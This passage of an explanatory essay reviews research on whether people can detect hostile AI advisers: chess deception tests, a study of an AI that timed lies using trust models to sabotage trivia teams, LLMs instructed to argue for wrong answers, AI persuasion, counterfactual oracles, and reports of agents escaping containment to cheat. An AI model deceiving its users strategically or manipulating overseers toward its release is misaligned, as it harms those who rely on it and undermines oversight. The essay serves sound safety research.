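Both moves were good for Black, so choosing the wrong one would have mattered little. In the second position, where readers could question the advisers, the better pawn move gave White an advantage worth about two pawns and the other gave Black an equally large one. One reader asked detailed questions and even bluffed about planning to ignore both advisers, but ended up 75% confident in the dishonest one. The refutation began with a simple pawn capture, which the reader had never asked the honest adviser about. A weaker player picked the honest adviser in both positions because the dishonest ones had left out some of the opponent's replies.

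The test shows that a liar need not be the stronger player. Knowing which moves were better was enough for the creator to mislead someone with a higher rating. The test had too few readers to show how often people are fooled.

### An AI that learnt when to lie

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, tested a hostile AI on 25 teams of three university students. Each team played 25 rounds of trivia. In every round, the students chose a difficulty level, answered the question alone, saw the AI's answer and discussed it. Each student then divided points among the three students and the AI according to how much they trusted each one's answer. The team scored the points given to participants who had answered correctly, and everyone learnt the correct answer before the next round.

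For the first ten rounds the AI was right 75% of the time. In the other fifteen, without the students knowing, it tried to lower the team's score. The students would have stopped trusting it if it had lied in every round, so it used a model of how trust changes to estimate how much damage each lie would do.

Musaffar and colleagues compared two such models. The simpler one comes from earlier research on how people come to trust machines. It counts an adviser's right answers, $n_s$, and wrong ones, $n_f$, and gives each kind its own weight. The expected level of trust is

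$$\frac{1 + w_s n_s}{2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f}$$

Suppose an adviser has been right eight times and wrong twice. If both weights are 1, trust is 9/12, or 75%, and another mistake lowers it to 69%. If a wrong answer counts three times as much as a right one, trust is 56%, and another mistake lowers it to 47%. The model then adjusts each student's trust in the four participants so that the shares add up to one.

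The other model was a small neural network. It used only the last few rounds as input and had learnt from earlier games how teams distributed their points. It predicted the students' behaviour better than the formula did, perhaps because people do more than count right and wrong answers.

Average scores fell in the last fifteen rounds with both versions of the AI. For the 13 teams whose AI used the neural network, such a drop would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. For the 12 teams whose AI used the formula, it would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the formula's attack may not have worked.

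The questions had not become noticeably harder. Teams chose hard ones 47% of the time before the attack and 49% during it, and average accuracy at each level of difficulty fell by at most two percentage points. But the teams had also lost the AI's help, which would have lowered their scores even if it had begun making mistakes at random. The neural network did significantly more damage than the formula, which suggests that the choice of when to lie mattered. A comparison with random mistakes would have been more convincing, but no team faced an AI that made them.

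The students noticed that something was wrong. Under the more effective attack, they gave steadily fewer points to the AI's answers, but by then the attack had done much of its damage. They gave the AI more points on difficult questions, where they were least able to check its answers. In one team, after the AI had been right in the first three rounds, a student leaned towards an answer in the fourth "only because AI" had chosen it.

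The attack also lowered the scores of all four language models that Musaffar and colleagues tested. The researchers gave the models the teams' records and discussions and asked them to divide the points. Overall, one model did slightly better than the students and three did slightly worse. The attack lowered scores most for the two models designed to reason step by step, mainly because they had done best before it.

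Trivia players with honest AI teammates can trust them too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, skilled players who began with a wrong answer failed to adopt the AI's correct one 3.9% of the time, more than twice as often as the AI talked them out of a right one. With practice, their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds in which they discussed the AI's suggestions. Players who learn from this to trust AI more would do worse against the AI that Musaffar and colleagues built.

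Neither trivia contest had a skill gap like the one between a club player and a chess engine. The hostile AI's advantage was that it knew the answers, which were facts a teammate might also know.

### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how people learn whether an adviser is reliable. It used 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, such as whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone sitting in a canoe drops a rock from the canoe into the water. It goes down, but only 19% of the students who tried this question got it right.

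Participants first answered all the questions alone and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

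In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the fourth, it was either GPT-5 or another participant. The table shows how often people ended up choosing the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Adviser and feedback | Participant's own answer | After a perfect record | After a half-right record | After an always-wrong record |
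|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with feedback (experiment 1) | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| AI, no feedback (experiment 2) | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| AI, with feedback (experiment 3) | Sure and right | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| AI, no feedback (experiment 3) | Sure and right | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| AI, with feedback (experiment 4) | Sure, right half the time | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Person, with feedback (experiment 4) | Sure, right half the time | 51% | 45% | not tested |

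People relied less on an adviser that had been wrong, but only if they learnt the correct answer after each conversation. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so it does not show that people preferred the adviser with the worse record.

Even with feedback, people did not fully adjust. In the first experiment, 61% still followed the adviser on the fifth question after seeing it get the first four wrong. They were unsure of their own answers, but Jones and colleagues estimate that only about 40% would have switched by chance. Few people seem to have treated the adviser's advice as a reason to choose the other answer.

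### Feedback can help a patient liar

The third experiment is the most informative about hostile advisers. Its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it. The "helpful" adviser therefore gave good advice four times and then bad advice, as a hostile adviser trying to gain trust might do.

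The adviser that misled people after four good answers talked 67% of them out of a right answer with feedback, compared with 38% without it. Each group had about 50 people, so chance would rarely produce a difference this large. Feedback had the opposite effect on the adviser that was always wrong, reducing its success rate from 48% to 21%.

Bayes' rule predicts this, because the participants had no reason to suspect that the fifth question was different. Changing their minds would usually have been sensible with an honest adviser that had answered four hard questions correctly.

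In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had a track record. By the fifth conversation, a perfect record raised this to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance, while a record of being right half the time lowered it to 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly begin with high trust in AI advisers and lose it when they see mistakes. These participants were far less cautious than the player in the calculations, who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the adviser is friendly.

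People were also better at noticing bad advice than at acting on what they noticed. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, but most still followed it on the last question. In the second, which gave no feedback, they often rejected false claims in the early conversations, when they were confident of their own answers, but they were just as willing to follow the same adviser in the fifth conversation. Perhaps they were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

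Participants also could not tell whether the always-wrong adviser had made honest errors or had instructions to mislead them. They rated the two explanations almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The distinction matters because a hostile adviser may be most dangerous where it has been right so far.

### Hints, people and machines

Some participants in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a message from an "LLM Assistant" naming the answer it claimed was correct. This persuaded 17% of them on the last question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Among those who got feedback, 25% followed the message if the assistant had always been right before, and 6% if it had always been wrong.

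The track record therefore mattered even when the adviser gave no reasons. Conversation made the adviser more persuasive in general, but there was little sign that people used the conversation to learn more about its reliability. They seem mainly to have kept a rough count of right and wrong answers, much as the simpler trust model of Musaffar and colleagues assumes.

Human advisers were less persuasive than the AI. Across the five conversations in the fourth experiment, people ended up with a human adviser's answer 65% of the time and with GPT-5's 83% of the time. Human advisers with a perfect record had no significant advantage over those who had been right half the time.

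The most likely reason is that these advisers knew no more than the people they advised. They came from the same pool of participants, and Jones and colleagues had randomly assigned the answers they argued for. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Someone advised this way would learn from feedback that the adviser's answer was right, but the explanation would suggest that the adviser had been lucky.

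The comparison is therefore as much between advisers with and without a skill gap as between machines and people. A human physics expert might have gained as much from a good record as GPT-5 did. Participants were not told whether their adviser was a person, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. Its messages were about four times as long as those of the human advisers.

Flattery early in a conversation was associated with success, even after Jones and colleagues controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. Participants who reported more expertise in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

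### When the truth had an advantage

People could protect themselves by arguing with their adviser if false advice were harder to defend than true advice. Jones and colleagues tested this by pooling the conversations in which the adviser's record could not have affected the result. For participants who were 50% confident in their own answer, the AI was about equally persuasive whether it argued for the truth or against it. For those who were 90% confident, true claims had an advantage of about 17 percentage points.

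Nearly all of that advantage came from people who were confident and right. The AI could persuade about 82% of people to give up a right answer if they were 50% confident in it, but only 60% if they were 90% confident. Confidence did less to stop people from giving up wrong answers.

However, participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They gave only about a fifth of their original answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. Jones and colleagues had picked questions that mislead people, so confidence is probably a better guide in everyday matters. But people usually consult an adviser about things they are unsure of, and the truth had no advantage in the study when participants were unsure.

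True advice was more persuasive than false advice only in conversation. In the early rounds without feedback, bare hints persuaded 25% of people when they were true and 32% when they were false. Advisees can check an argument, and some false claims are very hard to argue for. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and reaches its full size on day ten, so it was half that size on day nine. GPT-4.5 had to argue for day five, and it conceded in 54% of those conversations.

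Such concessions were rare on other questions, but the AI conceded almost exclusively when its assigned answer was false. Excluding those conversations made the overall advantage of truth slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, though Jones and colleagues had removed the sourdough question by then. People in the earlier experiments may have been protected partly because the adviser was bad at following instructions to lie.

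Human advisers did better when arguing for the truth. On the last question, they succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. They did worst, succeeding 26% of the time, when arguing for a false answer they had originally rejected. People may find it hard to argue convincingly for something they don't believe. The difference between GPT-5 and the human advisers in this respect could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to have the same difficulty.

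The participants had some disadvantages that an advisee with more at stake would not have. They earned nothing extra for being right, and in the first experiment their conversations averaged 1.2 minutes. All five took place in one session, so the results are weak evidence about people who use the same adviser for months. The skill gap was large in one sense, because the students in the first three experiments did no better than guessing on these questions. But someone who knows the answer to the canoe question can explain it in a few sentences, and an engine's best move often can't be explained that way.

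### Learning without feedback

Earlier research had suggested that people can recognise a good adviser without learning the right answers. Most of it used a judge-adviser system, in which people make a decision before seeing advice and again afterwards. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, and that advisers gain a reputation quickly but lose a good one more easily than they gain it. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments also lost trust more readily than they gained it, but they gave the AI's advice far more weight.

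In one of Yaniv and Kleinberger's studies, people guessed the dates of historical events and received an adviser's estimate with a range. Even without feedback, they could tell better advisers from worse ones. Jones and colleagues describe several clues that participants could have used. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 clearly knows little history, and one who gives a range of nine centuries is admitting to knowing little. A guess of 1778 may be close enough to what the advisee half remembers to seem credible.

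A choice between two answers gives people fewer clues about an adviser than a numerical guess does. Both answers to the canoe question sound possible, so a wrong choice does not expose the adviser the way a guess of 1450 would. An adviser that can talk may also explain away an answer that sounds absurd, whereas the human advisers in the older studies sent only numbers or simple choices.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, examined another clue, which is whether the adviser agrees with the advisee when the advisee is confident. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the advisee is right with probability *p*, and the adviser is right with probability *a*. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

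$$pa + (1-p)(1-a)$$

An advisee who is right 70% of the time will agree on 66% of questions with an adviser who is right 90% of the time, and on 54% with an adviser who is right 60% of the time. Over many questions, the advisee will be able to tell which adviser is better. Focusing on confident answers widens this gap, as long as those answers are more often right.

If the advisee is right only half the time, however, the formula gives 50% whatever the adviser's accuracy, so the advisee can't judge the adviser by how often they agree. Jones and colleagues set up their experiments this way. In the first four conversations, each participant had originally been right twice and wrong twice, always with high confidence, and the adviser agreed with them exactly twice. Participants therefore couldn't use agreement as a clue, as Pescetelli and Yeung's could, which probably explains much of the difference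 between the results.

The clue would have been weak even without this arrangement, because only 55% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were right. On such questions, an adviser that was always right would agree with participants 55% of the time, and one that was always wrong would agree 45% of the time. If participants' mistakes were independent, a participant would need about 270 of these questions to tell the two advisers apart with 95% reliability.

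Agreement is also misleading when the adviser and advisee tend to make the same mistakes. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people could learn an adviser's accuracy without feedback when its judgements were independent of their own, but that their trust became distorted when they were not. An adviser that works out what the advisee already thinks and repeats it will always agree, but will be no more accurate than the advisee. Training an AI on people's approval can reward this behaviour.

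On the hardest questions, people who trust the adviser that agrees with them can end up trusting the wrong one. Since 19% of students got the canoe question right, an adviser that always tells the truth would agree with 19% of them, and one that always lies would agree with the other 81%. In the stalemate endgame, a club player who trusted whichever adviser usually agreed with him would side with the one that told him to capture the queen.

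## Whether practice with narrow advisers prepares people for a general one

Miller and colleagues suggest that people who may one day build a general oracle should first practise on chess advisers, some of which are trying to deceive them. A club player who trusts the wrong adviser loses a game and can start another, but someone who trusts the wrong general oracle might not get a second chance.

Practice could help in two ways. Researchers might discover rules for using advice that also work with a general AI, such as following only advice one can understand. The players might also get better at noticing deception and deciding how much to trust an adviser. A good rule would be useful even if the players' skill did not carry over, because people who have never played could follow it.

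### The case for practice

Experimenters can easily run thousands of chess games, changing one thing at a time, such as message length or the share of hostile advisers, and can widen the skill gap as far as they like. Suppose a player rated 1500 switches moves only when the adviser gives a line of play they can follow. If this rule protects them from hostile advisers rated 1800, 2400 and 3400, there is some reason to hope it would work across a larger gap. If it fails at 2400, nobody should rely on it with a general oracle.

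Miller and colleagues would then repeat the experiments in other games. If the same rules worked in many of them, the rules might also work with a general oracle. If the rules worked only under certain conditions, people could plan to use the oracle only under those conditions. Miller and colleagues still call the oracle approach only moderately promising and expect it to work for a short time at best.

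Players would also experience betrayal when little is at stake. Someone who follows thirty good recommendations and then loses by following the next may remember the loss better than a written warning. Miller and colleagues add that AlphaZero's strange style may make it a better stand-in for a general AI, because players are less likely to assume that it thinks like a person. That advantage will shrink as players adopt its ideas.

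### Rewarding an oracle only for unread answers

Chess could partly test a proposal for rewarding oracles safely. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which an extremely intelligent oracle has the goal of escaping and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. If escaping brings the highest reward, the oracle will give that answer.

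Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers a question, one of two things happens:

- Usually, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people then read the answer.
- Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

$$R = I_E \times S(F, o)$$

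where $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a score that is highest on average for an honest estimate. One such score is $-(F-o)^2$. A manipulative answer earns nothing when people read it. As long as the oracle cannot tell in advance whether an erasure will happen, it does best by giving an accurate answer every time.

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with fictional companies whose profits depend on the forecast. Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. If people do see one, the company earns 70% of that plus 60% of the predicted profit. A counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published forecasts would predict 10.5, which would come true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).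 The second forecast is more accurate, but only because it changed the company's profit.

When people ask about a future danger, the useful answer describes what will happen if they do nothing, because they want to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning.

The method works only for questions that an automatic system can settle. To learn whether a treatment works, someone would have to test it even when the oracle's answer had been erased, without knowing what that answer was. People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might predict this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

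Miller and colleagues say that chess could be used to test, in part, whether such oracles are safe and practical, but they give no design. In one possible version, the adviser names a move and the player's chance of winning with it. In one game out of twenty, nobody sees the message. A computer makes the move and finishes the game, using a program that imitates the player. The adviser then scores $2Fo - o^2$, where *F* is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and *o* is the chance of winning that the adviser gave. This is a case of Armstrong and O'Rourke's general formula. If the best move wins 70% of the time, naming it and saying 70% earns 0.49 on average. Saying 90% earns 0.45, and naming a move that wins half the time earns at most 0.25. The adviser therefore does best by naming the strongest move and giving its honest estimate of the chance of winning.

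Such an experiment would show how many erased games the adviser needs, since it learns only from those, and whether its advice is still useful to a player who reads it. It would provide little evidence about escape, because a chess program has no opportunity to escape. The design removes only the reward for manipulation, so a system that had picked up another goal in training might still manipulate people to achieve it.

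Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is a low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of answers that people consider safe. A chess adviser that can only name a move is similar. With about 32 legal moves, each recommendation carries five bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that individually safe answers can be dangerous in combination, so the oracle should maximize only the reward for its next answer. A hostile chess adviser optimizes for the outcome of the whole game, and forty recommendations may be enough to lead a player into a trap.

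### Rehearsals, results and repetition

One objection is that a chess player can play out a plan before choosing it, while a government deciding whether to release a powerful AI cannot. Experimenters can forbid rehearsals, as *Deception Chess* did, but many real plans allow partial ones. Doctors test drugs on small groups, and engineers test bridges in simulations. Letting the player rehearse under slightly different conditions, such as against a weaker opponent, would therefore be more realistic. A hostile adviser could then recommend a plan that works in the rehearsal but fails in the game, and the player would learn how far to trust a successful test.

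Chess players also see results quickly and can always play another game, unlike people deciding about a new drug. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser that had given four good answers was better at misleading people if they had seen that those answers were right. Practice at chess could likewise teach people the bad habit of trusting whichever adviser has helped recently.

Experimenters could deal with this by withholding all results until the end, or by making one randomly chosen game worth as much as the other fifty together. Players who lost the big game after an adviser had helped them in earlier ones, as in the trap-door game, might learn to ask what an adviser stands to gain from their trust. But they would still know a betrayal was likely at some point, while people who use an AI adviser every day for years may stop expecting one.

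### An adviser that can talk people round

Miller and colleagues concede that chess would be no useful training against an AI that could "hack its human controllers' brains" and make them act against their own interests. No known system can do this, but current systems are already better at persuasion than human experts.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss British policy questions with a language model or a human persuader. Participants did not know which one they were talking to. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. The table shows how many points human persuaders moved them, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how many points further the AI moved them.

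| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in the same study, which did slightly better than the AI average used in the other rows.

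Forty-three debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. Go professionals improved after studying superhuman programs, but they had years to do it. The debaters were also learning to persuade, so their results don't show whether practice would help people resist persuasion.

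The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could provide. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The claims did not need to be true, since participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

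At follow-up, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But getting someone to approve a single decision doesn't require a lasting effect. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Some months later, neither had a detectable effect on new donations, but the charity had already received the earlier ones.

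The participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers, and policy questions have no agreed correct answers. The study therefore shows that AI can change people's minds, but not how often it could talk them into a disastrous decision. A chess adviser that sends only moves cannot prepare anyone for such conversations, but one that includes a language model could also talk to the player. Experimenters could then compare bare moves, fifty-word messages and unlimited conversation. If a fifty-word limit greatly reduced the harm from hostile advisers but only slightly reduced the benefit from friendly ones, it would be an easy rule to try with a general oracle, although it would not stop a system that could do its damage in fifty words.

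### What success at chess would prove

Developers who beat a chess adviser could become overconfident, as Miller and colleagues fear. Such an adviser has information only about the board. It can't find out what its player is afraid of or offer them money, so beating it shows only that a person can handle an easier case than a general adviser.

Failure with narrow advisers would be more informative than success. If careful players kept losing to hostile chess advisers even when most of the advisers were friendly, that would be a bad sign for dealing with a general adviser. It would not prove that people would fail, because an institution could spend months and hire specialists to examine an oracle's answer, while a chess player has a few minutes. To limit overconfidence, trainers could keep strengthening the advisers until every trainee lost, and have trainees predict beforehand how many betrayals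 they would catch.

Whether the skill itself carries over is a separate question, and the experiments on advice provide little evidence about it:

- The trivia players in *AI, Take the Wheel* made fewer errors with practice, but they were still playing the same game with an honest AI.
- The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas did better on new puzzles, but the puzzles illustrated the same ideas.
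- Without feedback, people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues rejected false claims they were confident about, then followed the same adviser on another question. Their doubts did not carry over even from one conversation to the next.

None of these experiments trained people with advisers in one subject and tested them in another, as a test of the chess proposal would have to. Researchers could randomly assign people to play fifty chess games with either a mixture of friendly and hostile advisers or only friendly ones. Both groups would then get medical advice from an adviser that might be hostile.

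The test would have to count rejected good advice as well as accepted bad advice. Suppose the first group accepted 40% of bad advice and 70% of good advice, while the second accepted 60% of bad advice and 90% of good advice. The training would have made people more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad, yet it would look like a success if the test counted only accepted bad advice.

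### Is judging a plan easier than making one?

AI alignment researchers disagree about how well people can judge work they could not have done themselves. Paul Christiano expects judging work to be easier than producing it. John Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that the difference in difficulty is large enough to rely on.

Everyday experience offers some support for Christiano's view. Confirming a short checkmate is easier than finding it, and most people who couldn't build a bridge can tell when one has collapsed. An advisee can also ignore whatever they can't check and still gain from the rest.

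*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* illustrates the opposing worry with a 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Both made reasonable points, and the many people following it had no idea who was right. Research by a stronger AI might be similarly hard to judge. One commenter adds that the danger is work whose flaws are so subtle that it is hard to tell from good work. He says correcting a language model's mathematics or unusual algorithms seems to take longer than doing the work himself.

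The essay's reply is that people could judge how an AI reaches its conclusions instead of the conclusions. Graders would check whether it changes its mind when the evidence changes and says what it is unsure about. They would use questions they have no strong opinions on, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Developers could also withhold everything published after 2020 and see whether the AI predicts later events or rediscovers later findings.

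The essay concedes that this fails if the AI is already pursuing some other goal, because the AI could reason well only when people could check its reasoning. A critic points out that the AI would have to be unable to tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate. Hiding that difference might mean withholding so much knowledge from the AI that it would be useless for many kinds of research.

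The two views predict different results as a chess adviser gets stronger. Suppose a player who listens selectively gains *g* from a friendly adviser and loses *h* to a hostile one. If *p* is the chance that the adviser is friendly, listening pays when $pg > (1-p)h$, or

$$p > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

Here are some made-up numbers, in percentage points of the player's expected score:

| Situation | Gain from a friendly adviser | Loss from a hostile adviser | Friendliness needed |
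|---|---|---|---|
| 400-point skill gap | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| 1,200-point gap, judging stays easy | 25 | 5 | 17% |
| 1,200-point gap, judging becomes hard | 25 | 25 | 50% |

If Christiano is right, the threshold should stay low as the gap widens, because players will keep rejecting most of the bad advice. If Wentworth and Yudkowsky are right, it should rise, because a stronger hostile adviser will find more mistakes that the player can't see. The full 2020 experiment would directly measure how the threshold changes as the gap widens.

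The evidence so far is mixed. In the oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, the weaker side was generally less likely to win as the gap in ability grew. But Lean can check a proof from an adviser of any strength. Elasky and colleagues also found that a critic's help depended on whether the judge checked its claims, not on how much better the stronger model was at solving the problems. The answer may depend more on the task than on the gap. A chess experiment could separate the effects of task and gap by comparing recommendations that a player can verify in a few moves with ones that depend on a long search.

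### Systems that act, and one that would not

People may not first meet a general AI as an adviser, which is what all of this practice prepares them for. In 2026, developers were already giving their strongest systems the means to act. That September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* about recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and launched cyberattacks. The agents acted without asking, so nobody had the chance to reject a recommendation.

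Other systems do whole pieces of work and leave a person to approve them. According to OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*, a version of the company's GPT-6.2 Astra model met every requirement on 20.8% of 120 legal assignments, such as reviewing leases and drafting outlines for questioning witnesses. That was the best score in the comparison, but about four assignments in five missed at least one requirement. A lawyer who has to find the problem is in much the same position as a chess advisee, except that the lawyer must judge a long document instead of one move. Practice with advisers could help people who approve an AI's work, as long as they have time to review it.

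Bengio is also leading an attempt to build a powerful AI that does not act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own and few means of affecting the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a mathematical argument for its safety. The design has three main parts:

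1. The system labels most of what it reads as claims that someone made, not as facts. It then learns to explain why people say things instead of imitating them.
2. It learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed collection of data. Training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses a prediction.
3. Before releasing an answer, it compares the risk of harm from answering with the risk from staying silent. If answering raises the odds of harm by more than a set factor, it withholds the answer.

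Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the system stays silent and 5% if it answers. Answering then raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to 5:95, about fivefold. A system that allows at most a threefold rise would not answer.

Like the counterfactual oracle, this predictor gains nothing from influencing its readers. Bengio and colleagues argue that to cause a disaster, it would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible predictors would do this, and training does not push towards them, so under the paper's assumptions the chance of ending up with one is small.

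The argument does not cover honest mistakes or people who misuse accurate answers. It also relies on the best estimate of danger that the data allow, so it could miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling step must achieve but do not supply a finished method for it.

BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that Bengio launched LawZero, the non-profit developing the system, in June 2025. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars for more researchers and computing power. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, describes the system as still being built.

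If LawZero's system works, people will have an adviser that is honest but sometimes wrong. Practice at spotting betrayal would then matter less than learning to use honest advice they can't fully understand, which patients and chess players in earlier experiments already found hard. LawZero also wants the system to monitor AI agents and block dangerous actions. Bengio said at the launch that such a monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it watches, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The people relying on it would have to decide whether to trust judgements they could not check.
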